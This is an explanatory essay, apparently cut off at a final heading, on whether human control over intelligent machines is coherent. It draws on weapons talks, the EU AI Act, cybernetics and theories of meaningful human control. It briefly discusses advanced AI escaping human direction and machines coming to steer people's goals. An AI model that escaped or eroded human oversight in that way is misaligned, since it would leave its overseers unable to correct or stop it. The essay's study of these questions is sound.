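# Is human control over intelligent machines a coherent ideal?

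## The demand for human control and the case against it

Human control over an intelligent machine is people's ability to set its goals and reliably direct its behaviour, including by stopping it. Diplomats want it for weapons, legislators want it for software that screens job applicants or recognises faces, and the heads of one leading AI company want it for systems that may exceed human intelligence. Some philosophers and social scientists reply that the ideal is flawed because nobody is in the position of a controller. In their view, people who work with such machines are not separate from them, since they perceive, judge and act through the machines, and the machines depend on people in turn.

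### Who asks for human control

On 21 November 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, agreed in Geneva to start drawing up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and gave themselves two years. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), some states objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "elaborate". Even so, the states went further than they had in 2023, when they asked a group of government experts only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Accounts differ on how much further. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes talks that ended without a treaty mandate after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Campaigners had hoped for more because in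 August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that wants a binding treaty, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text.

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) shows what governments might mean by control. The version of 18 December 2025 describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the weapon. These two passages are compatible because the control the experts describe doesn't require an operator to intervene in each engagement. Under the text, those responsible for the weapon should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system should not be able to change its mission significantly without a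 human, even through machine learning in the field. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should carry a mechanism that destroys or disables it. States should also work against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. None of this is binding yet. The experts agreed on the wording only provisionally and left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

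The European Union already has a law. Its AI Act puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and under the European Commission's *Article 14* the companies that provide such systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
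- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their body or face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

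These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU's legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, law enforcement and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The article itself also has a weakness. Its drafters knew that a person with a stop button may never press it, and their remedy was to make that person aware of the tendency. According to the legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act*, the emphasis on providers does not adequately address two causes of automation bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it.

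The third demand comes from OpenAI, a company that builds the machines. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They call human control both a reason to keep building AI and a reason to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their two principles, that the limits may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a company should have to show it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman do not say where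 that threshold lies, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it, so for now the proposal is a statement of intent.

The three demands share a word but little else. In the weapons talks the controller is a commander, in Article 14 it is an employee with a screen and a stop button, and for Altman and Brockman it is humanity. One of these can have control while another lacks it. A commander may be unable to recall a particular missile even though the state firmly controls when and where its forces use such missiles. Every employee in Europe could have a working stop button while people as a whole lost their say over where the technology was going. An objection that defeats one of the demands may therefore leave the others intact.

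### An air-defence crew

A small military unit illustrates the vocabulary. Suppose that a radar scans the sky, and that its software combines the echoes into tracks and labels each one as friendly, hostile or unknown. An operator watches the tracks on a screen and reports to a commander, who decides whether to fire an interceptor, a missile that destroys other missiles and steers itself to its target after launch. The operator cannot see the sky directly, so everything the operator knows about it, including any evidence that the software has made a mistake, comes through the machine.

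An agent is something that acts. On the usual philosophical account, an agent must be able to form intentions and carry them out, so the operator and the commander are agents and the radar is a tool. Other accounts count anything that makes a difference to what people do as an agent, including the radar. Machine autonomy is less demanding than the autonomy philosophers attribute to persons. A machine is autonomous at a task if it can do the task without human intervention along the way, so the interceptor is autonomous at steering itself but not at choosing what to hit.

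Engineers and officers describe the human's place by reference to a loop:

- In the loop: a human must approve each action. The interceptor stays on its rail until the commander gives the order.
- On the loop: a human watches and can override. The software launches by itself unless the commander cancels in time.
- Off the loop: no human can intervene once the machine is started. The commander switches the battery to automatic, and after that nobody can call a launch off.

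The US Department of Defense sorts its weapons in much the same way, but calls the last category "out of the loop". When the commander approves every launch, the battery does not fit the description of an autonomous weapon used by the UN expert group (GGE on LAWS). On automatic, it may well fit, because the group includes weapons that people can use merely to destroy objects, although it leaves room to exclude certain types later. Article 14 would not apply to the crew in any mode, because the European Commission lists systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes as exempt.

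Terms like "in the loop" describe a person's position in a system but very little of what that person can achieve there. A commander in the loop who has four seconds and a single coloured symbol to judge by may have less control over events than one who is out of the loop but carefully chose the hour, the sector of sky and the type of target beforehand. Many people in the weapons debate therefore ask for "meaningful human control", which means more than a person being present or pressing a button. Some philosophers define it by how well a machine responds to human reasons.

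The battery also depends on people other than its operator. Engineers at the manufacturer chose how fast an object must fly before the software labels it hostile. Technicians maintain the radar, and a ministry wrote the rules on when to fire. A sociotechnical system is a machine together with the people and organisations that build, run, maintain and regulate it. A hybrid is any combination of people and machines treated as a single acting unit, such as the operator with the radar, or the whole battery.

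Entanglement means that human and machine actions depend on each other, so neither can be fully described or explained alone. The operator believes that a missile is coming because of a label on a screen. The label is there because of a threshold the engineers set, and perhaps because the operator reclassified a similar track an hour earlier. A full explanation of why the crew fired must therefore include both the people and the equipment.

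### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the case against human control is short.

1. Control is a one-way relation between a controller and a distinct thing controlled. (This is the separateness premise.)
2. In practice, people and intelligent machines do not stand in such a one-way relation. The machine shapes what people perceive, judge and intend while people shape what the machine does, and the two act as a coupled whole. (This is the entanglement premise.)
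3. So no human controls an intelligent machine in the sense that the ideal requires.
4. An ideal that asks for such control is incoherent, and governments and companies should not build their rules on it.

The philosopher Sadjad Soltanzadeh comes close to saying outright that control runs in one direction, so the concept no longer fits once a technology influences decisions in ways that neither its users nor its designers determined. Hälterlein and Weber, in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, argue that people and learning machines constantly adjust to each other and act only as a whole. They add that effective human control over weapons that learn does not appear feasible unless users give up the speed that automation brings. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that the technologies around a human operator weaken the operator's capacity to decide,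 which complicates any hope of control.

These claims differ in strength. Soltanzadeh's claim is about what the word "control" can describe. Schwarz's "complicates" leaves room for a good deal of control. Hälterlein and Weber make a conditional claim, based partly on a screenshot from the Ethical AI Demonstrator, which belongs to a European fighter-aircraft project called the Future Combat Air System. They find in it a trade-off between human responsibility and the weapon's effectiveness, output that people cannot trace, and pressure to accept whatever the system recommends. One screenshot is weak support for a thesis about human-machine relations in general, but the trade-off hardly depends on it, because an incoming missile keeps flying while a commander checks a track.

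Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, so a defender of human control has to either reject one of those premises or accept step 3 and resist step 4.

Step 1 is a conceptual claim, and theories of control differ on whether a controller may also depend on the thing controlled. Step 2 is partly a factual claim, and it is easy to overstate. In the air-defence crew, the commander relies on the radar for beliefs about the sky, but not for the aim of protecting the city below. Each side can influence the other while only one sets the goal, and human control as defined above is largely about who sets the goal. A critic can answer that goals depend on beliefs, so a commander who fires whenever the screen shows a hostile label has in practice handed over the choice of what to destroy. Soltanzadeh makes a similar claim, that when commanders simply follow a system's recommendations, the system has more impact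 on the outcome than they do, even though they give the order. This is true of some crews some of the time, but it does not apply to a commander who sometimes rejects the label for good reasons.

Soltanzadeh also concedes that people can still exercise a high degree of agency over a machine through its design and through regulation, before anyone switches it on. This helps the defenders more than it may seem to, because much of what the UN experts mean by control happens at that stage, in the limits on area, duration and types of target. If so, the argument is strongest against the idea of a lone operator who masters a machine in real time, and much weaker against a state that decides in advance what the machine may do. Designers and regulators also work with software that shapes their judgement, as the critics can point out, but they have months and can compare several sources, which the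 operator without a window cannot.

### What "incoherent" could mean

The word "incoherent" in step 4 causes most of the trouble, because a critic who applies it to human control could be making any of four charges.

- It is contradictory: nothing could ever fit the description. An example would be a rule that a human must choose each target of a weapon that chooses every target alone.
- It is unattainable with real people and machines, though possible in principle. An example would be a rule that one operator must judge forty tracks on their merits in ten seconds.
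- It is self-defeating: the effort to achieve it leaves people with less of it. An example would be a rule that the commander must approve every launch, which after the thousandth approval has turned the order into a reflex.
- It is not worth wanting: people could have it and would be worse off. An example would be an override that crews use mostly to cancel correct warnings.

Each charge needs a different kind of support. A critic who charges contradiction must show that the definition of control rules out any case in which people control a machine they are thoroughly entangled with, because one possible case would refute the charge. The charge therefore depends heavily on the separateness premise, since entanglement does not contradict control if control does not have to be one-way.

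Whether control is unattainable is a question of evidence, and the answer always depends on the machine, the tempo and the level of training. Hälterlein and Weber's claim is of this kind, since by their own account slower weapons might be controllable. Defenders of human control have raised a worry of the same kind. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match what people want, might escape human direction, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Their reason is a gap in ability, not entanglement, and they conclude that companies should limit the machines, while seeing no cause to drop the ideal.

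A critic who claims that the ideal defeats itself would have to show that a strict approval rule makes commanders' decisions worse, by comparing crews that work under the rule with crews that do not. Automation bias is not enough evidence, because it shows only that people in the loop often fail to check the machine, and they might check even less without the rule. A critic who claims that control is not worth wanting would have to compare outcomes when people can override the machine with outcomes when they cannot, and also take a position on whether control has value apart from its results.

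Entanglement may instead only make control harder. In that case, the air-defence crew needs a second sensor that runs different software, more time before impact, or a commander with enough practice to know when the label is likely to be wrong.

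## What it means to control something

The charge of contradiction depends on the separateness premise, that control runs one way between two distinct things. This premise is false if people can control things that also influence them, and the textbook example is a household heating system.

### The thermostat and the boiler

A sensor on the wall measures the room's temperature. A switch compares it with the temperature someone has chosen and turns on the boiler if the room is too cold. As the boiler warms the room, the sensor measures again, and the switch turns the boiler off once the room is warm enough. This is a feedback loop, in which a system measures something, compares the measurement with a goal, acts, and measures again.

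Most people would say that a thermostat controls a boiler, and the boiler also affects the thermostat, because its heat makes the switch turn off. In every feedback loop, the controller senses the results of its actions, so it can be influenced by whatever it acts on. Without that influence it would control less well. For example, a timer that starts the boiler at six every morning affects the room without being affected by it, so it heats the room even during a heatwave.

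The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described two ways that parts of a system can interact in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), an early textbook on control and communication in animals and machines. In his terms, one part "dominates" another if it affects the other and is not affected in return, as when a microphone feeds an amplifier. If each part affects the other, there is feedback. Some regulators work without feedback by responding to the threat itself, like a mouse that runs for its hole when a cat approaches. A thermostat relies on feedback. When somebody opens a window, it responds only after the temperature has begun to fall, so it can never keep the temperature perfectly constant.

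The cybernetician Ranulph Glanville argued in *Inside every white box there are two black boxes* (1982) that which part of a feedback system counts as the controller depends on one's point of view. He went further in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), arguing that the switch and boiler in a heating system control each other: "Each is controller to the other's controlled." He thought engineers had overlooked this because they were used to thinking about energy. The signal from the room to the switch carries so little energy that they treated it as negligible, although as information it matters as much as the command from the switch to the boiler.

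If Glanville is right, the separateness premise is false, but this does little to help defenders of human control. On his view, when a person and a machine work together, neither is more the controller than the other.

But his argument moves too quickly from influence to control. Ashby's test for whether one part affects another is to change the first, keep everything else the same and watch the second. If someone turns the dial from 18 to 21 degrees, the room settles at about 21. If a plumber replaces the boiler with one twice as powerful, the switch turns on and off at different times, so the boiler does affect the switch. But the room still settles at about the temperature on the dial. So although the switch and the boiler influence each other, the dial determines the room's temperature, and the boiler doesn't determine the dial's setting.

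Glanville answers this too, arguing that a system's goal is visible only to an observer who is outside the system and unaffected by it. The resident who turns up the dial is inside, because the cold room made them do it. But Glanville denies only that anyone inside could establish the goal, not that it exists. The resident hardly needs an outside view to turn a dial and notice that the room gets warmer.

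### Sixteen disturbances and four responses

A controller also needs enough different responses to deal with whatever might go wrong. Ashby turned this into a theorem, the law of requisite variety, by imagining a game played on a table whose rows are disturbances and whose columns are responses. The responder sees the disturbance and then picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

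The theorem assumes that the responder chooses exactly one response to each disturbance and that no outcome appears twice in the same column. The second assumption means that if the responder always did the same thing, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. Under these assumptions, the responder cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c* in a table with *r* rows and *c* columns.

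Take a gunner whose shots the wind pushes off target by anything from 0 to 15 units, in whole numbers. That makes 16 disturbances. The gunsight has four settings, which take 0, 1, 2 or 3 units off the error. Any particular error can appear only once in each column, so it can appear at most four times in the whole table, and can be the result of at most four of the 16 winds. To cover all 16, the table must therefore produce at least 16/4 = 4 different errors. The gunner can reach this minimum as follows:

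| Push from the wind | Setting the gunner picks | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 8, 9, 10, 11 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 8 |
| 12, 13, 14, 15 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 12 |

The gunner hits the target in four of the 16 winds, which is the most that four settings allow, because each setting hits the target in only one wind. A single setting would produce 16 different errors. The gunner would need 16 settings to hit the target every time.

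Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of disturbances (D), responses (R) or outcomes (O), then V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R). The gunner faces 4 bits of disturbance and has 2 bits of response, so at least 2 bits of variety remain in the outcomes. Sometimes the surroundings absorb part of the disturbance before anyone responds, as thick walls do for a heated room. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference entry on the theorem, calls this "buffering" and subtracts a further constant, K, to account for it. For example, if pairs of winds had the same effect, each error could appear twice in a column and the minimum would fall from four to two.

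The theorem sets a minimum but doesn't guarantee anything beyond it. In one of Ashby's own tables, a responder with four moves can force one outcome every time, can force another only sometimes, and can never produce a third because the table doesn't contain it. The theorem also applies to the number of different outcomes, regardless of which are better. A gunner who wanted to lower the average miss would reduce each error as much as possible, up to 3 units. That leaves 13 different errors instead of four, but it lowers the average error from 6 units to just under 5.

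Within its assumptions, though, no invention can get round the law, because it is a fact about how a table can be filled in. It strictly limits how much the commander of the air-defence crew, who can only fire or hold, can control the result. If 16 kinds of attack would have 16 different results when the commander always responded the same way, then choosing between two responses still leaves at least eight different results.

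### When a machine supplies the missing responses

Suppose the gunner gets a computer that can reduce the error by any number of units from 0 to 15. Every shot now hits. The computer picks one of 16 corrections each time and the gunner picks none, so if we measure control by counting responses, the computer is in control.

Ashby defined control differently, adding to the game a controller who sets the target and whom the responder must obey. If the responder can cope with every disturbance, the controller can get any outcome in the table they choose. In his scheme, the responder regulates while the person who sets the target controls, and better regulation gives the controller more control.

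He also described how a few people could regulate far more than they could handle directly. In one example, twenty men have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't keep up by working the controls in each room, but they may succeed if they become mechanics and maintain 2,000 air conditioners. In another, a water bath needs its temperature corrected 100 times a day, or 36,500 times a year. If each correction is a choice between two options, and building a thermostat takes the equivalent of 1,000 such choices, the builder gets about 36 times as much regulation over a year as they put in. With the air conditioners, the additional regulation comes from their designers and manufacturers and from the rooms themselves, whose temperature the machines sense directly. The mechanics are entangled with their machines in the way the critics describe, and they could not control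 the rooms without that entanglement.

Ashby's remark about dictators seems to contradict this. People said that Hitler had total control over Germany, he wrote, but by the law his control amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more." One man can personally respond to only so many disturbances. To handle more, he needs others to respond for him, and they may have aims of their own. The mechanics have the same problem if the air conditioners stop following their settings. In both cases, control depends on Ashby's condition that the responder must obey.

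That condition also bears on Soltanzadeh's claim that a system has more impact than a commander who merely follows its recommendations. The software may well contribute more to each launch. In Ashby's scheme, the commander can still be in control if the software would have served a different target had the commander set one. This condition is demanding because a commander who relies on it has to find out whether the software would do this. Ashby's diagram shows no information about the outcome returning to the person who set the target. The air-defence crew does get this information, but through the same software.

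### Setting goals and getting them

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the writing on how people might lose control of AI never defines control. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of such states. Nobody can control whether they win a fair lottery, because nobody can win one reliably, and humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because it will happen whatever people do.

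Their definition separates the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. The entity may be a person, a company, a state or a research community, and it may overlap with its system to any degree. The United States put a man on the moon through a programme that employed up to 400,000 people and included parts of the government that had set the goal. A teacher is part of the system that makes the teacher's own lessons succeed. Because of this overlap, they distrust the phrase "someone controls something", which they think presupposes an asymmetry that may not exist.

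An entity in control has to meet four requirements:

- It can set goals and re-set them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
- Its system has a working control loop, which senses, decides and intervenes.
- The system has requisite variety, and actually uses it. A powerful boiler that someone has limited to half its output counts only for that half.
- The goals of the parts, where they affect the whole, are sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole and with each other.

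The fourth requirement matters most when the parts have goals of their own. A delivery company wants its parcels to arrive on time. It controls the deliveries by influencing its drivers, mainly through rules and incentives such as a bonus for meeting a target, and leaves control of the trucks to them. Chin and colleagues infer that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A shepherd with a dog can control a flock without controlling each sheep, and a delivery company that tried to steer every truck itself might deliver fewer parcels. Chin and colleagues cite Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people sometimes have to give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one.

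This is a reply to Glanville as well as to more recent sceptics. Watson and Brezovec, two social theorists whom Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a complex system and never command it. They recommend "attunement", which means watching how the system works and intervening in ways that fit its logic. Chin and colleagues answer that this is very close to how a company manages its drivers, so the disagreement is partly about words. Their better answer is that anyone who gives up the word "control" still needs a way to tell whether people can steer towards their goals in a given situation.

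The definition has a drawback for defenders of human control, though. It describes whether people get what they want, which Chin and colleagues acknowledge doesn't require direct control over AI systems. Human control in the sense that governments ask for requires that people have authority over machines. If a machine reliably grew everybody's food but nobody could switch it off, people would control their food supply under the new definition but not the machine, since an entity can control one goal and not another.

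There is also a loophole, because Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. A commander who gives up on protecting the city and aims only to stop one missile in ten might then still count as being in control. The rule against foregone conclusions doesn't prevent this, because stopping one missile in ten still takes some effort. To judge whether people have lost control, one therefore has to ask what goals they could have set and achieved before.

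### Control in several hands

Control also comes in degrees. Chin and colleagues mention the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who treats control as multidimensional and doubts that having it is always good. He distinguishes direct control, such as a driver turning the wheel, from indirect control, such as a passenger giving instructions to a chauffeur. He also distinguishes between more and less robust control. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in rain or when tired, while a poor one may manage only on a dry road after a good night's sleep. Similarly, an air-defence crew that copes well with one track on a clear day, but not with forty, has some control, but it isn't robust.

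On this view control has at least five dimensions, and different people can hold them. In the air-defence crew they might fall out like this:

| Dimension of control | Who mainly has it |
|---|---|
| The machine follows one's values, wishes or instructions | The ministry that wrote the rules on when to fire |
| One understands the machine | The manufacturer's engineers |
| One can monitor it | The operator |
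| One can intervene, often and precisely enough | The commander |
| One can change, update or stop it | The engineers for the software, the commander for a launch |

Someone who had all five in full, under all conditions, would have as much control as anyone could. No member of this crew comes close. The battery can still be under control, just as a ship can be under control even though its captain can't repair the engine. But dividing control can also leave each person with too little of it. If the operator sees a fault but can't tell the commander in time, the operator's ability to monitor and the commander's ability to intervene are useless.

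So to show that people lack control of the machine, a critic would have to look at everyone who has a share in controlling it, and at whether those shares fit together. Showing that the commander doesn't understand the software shows only that the commander lacks one dimension of control.

### A horse, a chauffeur, an army and a mood

Four familiar cases show how much of the separateness premise is worth keeping.

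A rider and a horse adjust to each other continually. The horse feels the reins and the rider's legs, the rider feels the horse's movements, and the horse may step round a hole that the rider hasn't seen. The rider is still in control. If the horse bolts for its stable, the rider loses control because the horse no longer goes where the rider wants to go. The two are still as closely coupled as before, so the coupling can't be what determines whether the rider has control.

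A passenger with a chauffeur can control where the car goes without knowing how to drive or even knowing the way, while the chauffeur controls the car itself. The chauffeur can also influence the passenger's choices, for example by reporting that a bridge is closed and suggesting another route. The passenger loses control when they ask the chauffeur to stop and the car keeps going.

Armies are usually stronger than the governments they serve. Ministers depend on their generals for much of what they know about a war, and they cannot supervise every soldier. A government still controls its army if it decides whether to fight, it can dismiss the generals, and the army complies. So a controller can be weaker and worse informed than what it controls. Such control may not be very robust, because a government that has it in peacetime can lose it in a crisis and may then have no other force to regain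 it with.

Managing one's own mood is a counterexample to the other half of the premise, that the controller and the controlled are distinct. A person and their mood aren't distinct the way a rider and a horse are. Few people can just decide to be cheerful, but many know that a run or some jazz will help. The mood also affects them, for instance by making a run seem pointless. If this is control only in a loose sense, that must be because it is indirect and unreliable, rather than because the person and the mood aren't separate. A person isn't separate from their own arm either, and raising it is about as clear a case of control as there is.

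In all four cases, the controller has a goal and can change it, and what happens reliably changes with it. Direct control, superior strength, better knowledge and even being distinct from the thing controlled are each missing from at least one case. If the rider had wanted to turn left, the horse would have turned left. Influence runs both ways in every case, but the horse's wish to go home doesn't settle where the rider wants to go. Moods are the hardest case, because a bad enough mood can take away even the wish to feel better, but at that point the person has stopped managing it.

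The premise that a controller must be separate from what it controls should therefore be replaced with a weaker one, that the thing controlled must follow the controller's goal and not set that goal itself. People and machines may depend on each other for everything they perceive and do while the people still decide what purpose this serves. A rider depends on a well-trained horse but still chooses where they go, so control and mutual dependence are not contradictory.

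### When the controlled thing can change the goal

The critics' best reply is to accept the weaker premise and argue that intelligent machines don't satisfy it. A thermostat affects what its owner wants only by making the room warmer or colder, and a horse can't talk its rider into a different destination. But a chauffeur can persuade a passenger to go somewhere else, and a machine that reasons and gives advice can persuade its user in the same way. If such a machine influences the user's goal as well as the means, the one asymmetry the four cases shared may disappear.

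It might disappear without any persuasion. Chin and colleagues point out that when an entity gains more ways to act, its goals often change, because outcomes that once seemed out of reach become worth pursuing. Their example is a person who becomes rich and acquires new wishes along with new means. Similarly, a better interceptor may change a government's aims without anyone intending it, by leading the government to defend a town it had written off or to take risks it used to avoid.

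Influencing someone's goal is different from settling it. If a chauffeur tells a passenger that a restaurant has closed and the passenger chooses another, the passenger has changed their goal because of what the chauffeur said, but has not lost any control. Everyone's goals have some source, and Chin and colleagues note that people's larger aims depend on values they may never have consciously chosen. If every outside influence on a goal destroyed control, a passenger who changed destination because of a weather forecast would also lose control of the car.

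The critic therefore needs a stronger claim, that people would come to want whatever the machine favoured. Ashby's test applies here too: researchers could give similar groups of people the same facts but machines that favour different goals, and see whether what people want follows the machine. If the effect were small, people would still be in control, and the machine would be one influence among many. If people adopted the machine's preference almost every time, their preferences would depend on the machine's instead of the other way round, as if the rider had come to want whatever the horse wanted. Watching them ride would not reveal this, because the horse would be going where the rider wanted in either case.

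## Meaningful human control as responsiveness to human reasons

If a machine is under control when it follows people's goals, we need to know what "following" means and how to check for it. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, have given the most developed answer. They wrote it for the weapons debate, where many people already accepted the phrase "meaningful human control" but nobody had a detailed theory of it.

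### Pressing a button without understanding

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, told delegates at the UN talks in Geneva that the demand starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, has no control in any substantive sense. Roff and Moyes then listed what increases control:

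- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
- a user who knows what outcome is sought, how the technology works and where it will operate;
- human action while the information is still relevant, and some means of intervening in time;
- people who know that they will have to answer for the result.

The list doesn't settle how much of each item is enough, and Roff and Moyes deliberately left that to politics. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted a theory to explain why such items matter. They point out that a person in the loop may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the morally important ones. Even someone whose action makes a difference may be unable to respond properly under pressure, like the air-defence commander who has four seconds to decide, or may be wrong about what the machine can do.

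### Guidance control

This account starts from a theory of free will. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control people need over their actions to be morally responsible for them. As compatibilists, they think that people can be responsible even if everything they do has causes. They argue that responsibility requires "guidance control", which depends on the mechanism, or process, that leads a person to act.

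The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances it would enable the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and lead them to act on it. A mechanism may let someone recognise a reason but not act on it. A person with agoraphobia, for example, may see that someone in the street needs help and agree that they ought to go out, but be unable to. The hypothetical circumstances matter only for what they reveal about the actual mechanism, much as one can call a glass fragile without dropping it.

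The mechanism must also be the agent's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it, which requires them to believe, on suitable evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to them because of this. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knowingly chose to rely on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the mechanism isn't their own because somebody else put it there.

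Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of what happens inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include the machines through which people act, and turn its two conditions into conditions on the whole system. They call these conditions tracking and tracing.

### Tracking: a tennis match, a husky and a missile

"Tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you see Federer serving for the match against Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the channel was showing last year's final between the same two players. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Your belief is true and well grounded, but it isn't knowledge, because you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. For Nozick, a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts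 been different.

A system under meaningful human control must track both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. It would register children at a target if there were any, and wouldn't if there were none. If the people's reasons changed, its behaviour would change too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so it isn't enough that it happens to do what people want.

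Their clearest example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well, but researchers found that it was relying on the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good score on familiar pictures can't reveal this flaw. Testing for it requires changing either the animal or the snow while keeping the other the same.

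A defence system that tracks the wrong fact can get people killed. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a British ship's system in the Falklands War classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because France, an ally, made Exocets, although Argentina had fired this one. They give no source for the story, but it illustrates the point even if the details are wrong. A system that classifies missiles by who made them rather than who fired them fails to track the relevant fact, and so fails to track the commander's reason, which is to shoot down enemy missiles, whatever their make.

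No system responds correctly to human reasons every time, so designers have to decide how much reliability a given purpose requires. They can also change the machine's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it drives in a lane that cyclists never enter.

### Tracing: a drunk driver and a pilot

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to control the car at that moment. We still hold the driver responsible because we can trace the crash to their decision to drink, which they made while sober and knowing they would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, we would trace the crash to that person instead.

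Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to cases with several people and a machine. Modern aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system that makes them swerve when another plane comes dangerously close. Pilots normally defer to it in a split-second emergency but can override it, for instance when the other plane's pilot has obviously overridden theirs. If a pilot discovers too late that the cockpit doesn't let them do what they ought to do, and they could have checked this before the flight, responsibility traces back to their failure to check. But no pilot can check everything, and each relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Responsibility may trace to one of these people if they failed, or to designers who didn't properly understand their own system. Designers also have a duty to build systems that pilots can check without undue difficulty.

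The tracing condition therefore requires at least one person, somewhere in the design or use of the system, who

1. understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have; and
2. understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the engineers who built the air-defence software know exactly when it mislabels aircraft, but assume that dealing with this is the commander's job. The commander accepts responsibility for every launch but thinks the labels are more reliable than they are. Together they have all the understanding that the condition requires, but the battery still fails the condition because no one person meets both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case of this kind as a responsibility gap. For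 them, the purpose of tracing is more to make sure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent the harm than to find a culprit afterwards.

This puts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between two camps in the debate over autonomous weapons. Some critics of these weapons insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replies that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures before they launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller needn't be close to the action in time or space. But they doubt that procedures are enough, because a rule that generals must understand the weapon and the conditions of its use doesn't ensure that they do. A general would have to judge whether the weapon can obey the law on that particular battlefield, whether staff could deactivate it at once, and whether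 the enemy could tamper with its software.

### No controller outside the machine

The critics' argument depends on the separateness premise, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't assume that the controller is separate from the machine. They cite the view, from philosophy and cognitive science, that the mind extends beyond the brain into the body and its tools, and they treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people decide and act. When the air-defence crew fires, the mechanism includes the radar, the software, the operator and the commander. On their account, whether the crew has control depends on whether this whole mechanism responds to the right reasons, and whether somebody understands it and accepts responsibility for it.

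On this account, entanglement is no more a threat to control than the fact that people decide with their brains. It can even improve control, since a commander with good radar can respond to facts that no unaided human could detect. Bad radar makes control worse because it gives the commander false information, not because the commander depends on it.

The account doesn't count every arrangement as human control, even though there is usually some human whose reasons a machine serves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that a robot of their day would fail if it decided by itself whom to attack on an unstructured battlefield. It couldn't reliably tell civilians who had apparently joined the fighting from other civilians, so it couldn't track the reasons that the laws of war require commanders to act on. Defenders of human control thus have a definition that some systems fail and that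 even thoroughly entangled systems can meet. If the definition captures control, this answers the charge of contradiction.

### Whose reasons?

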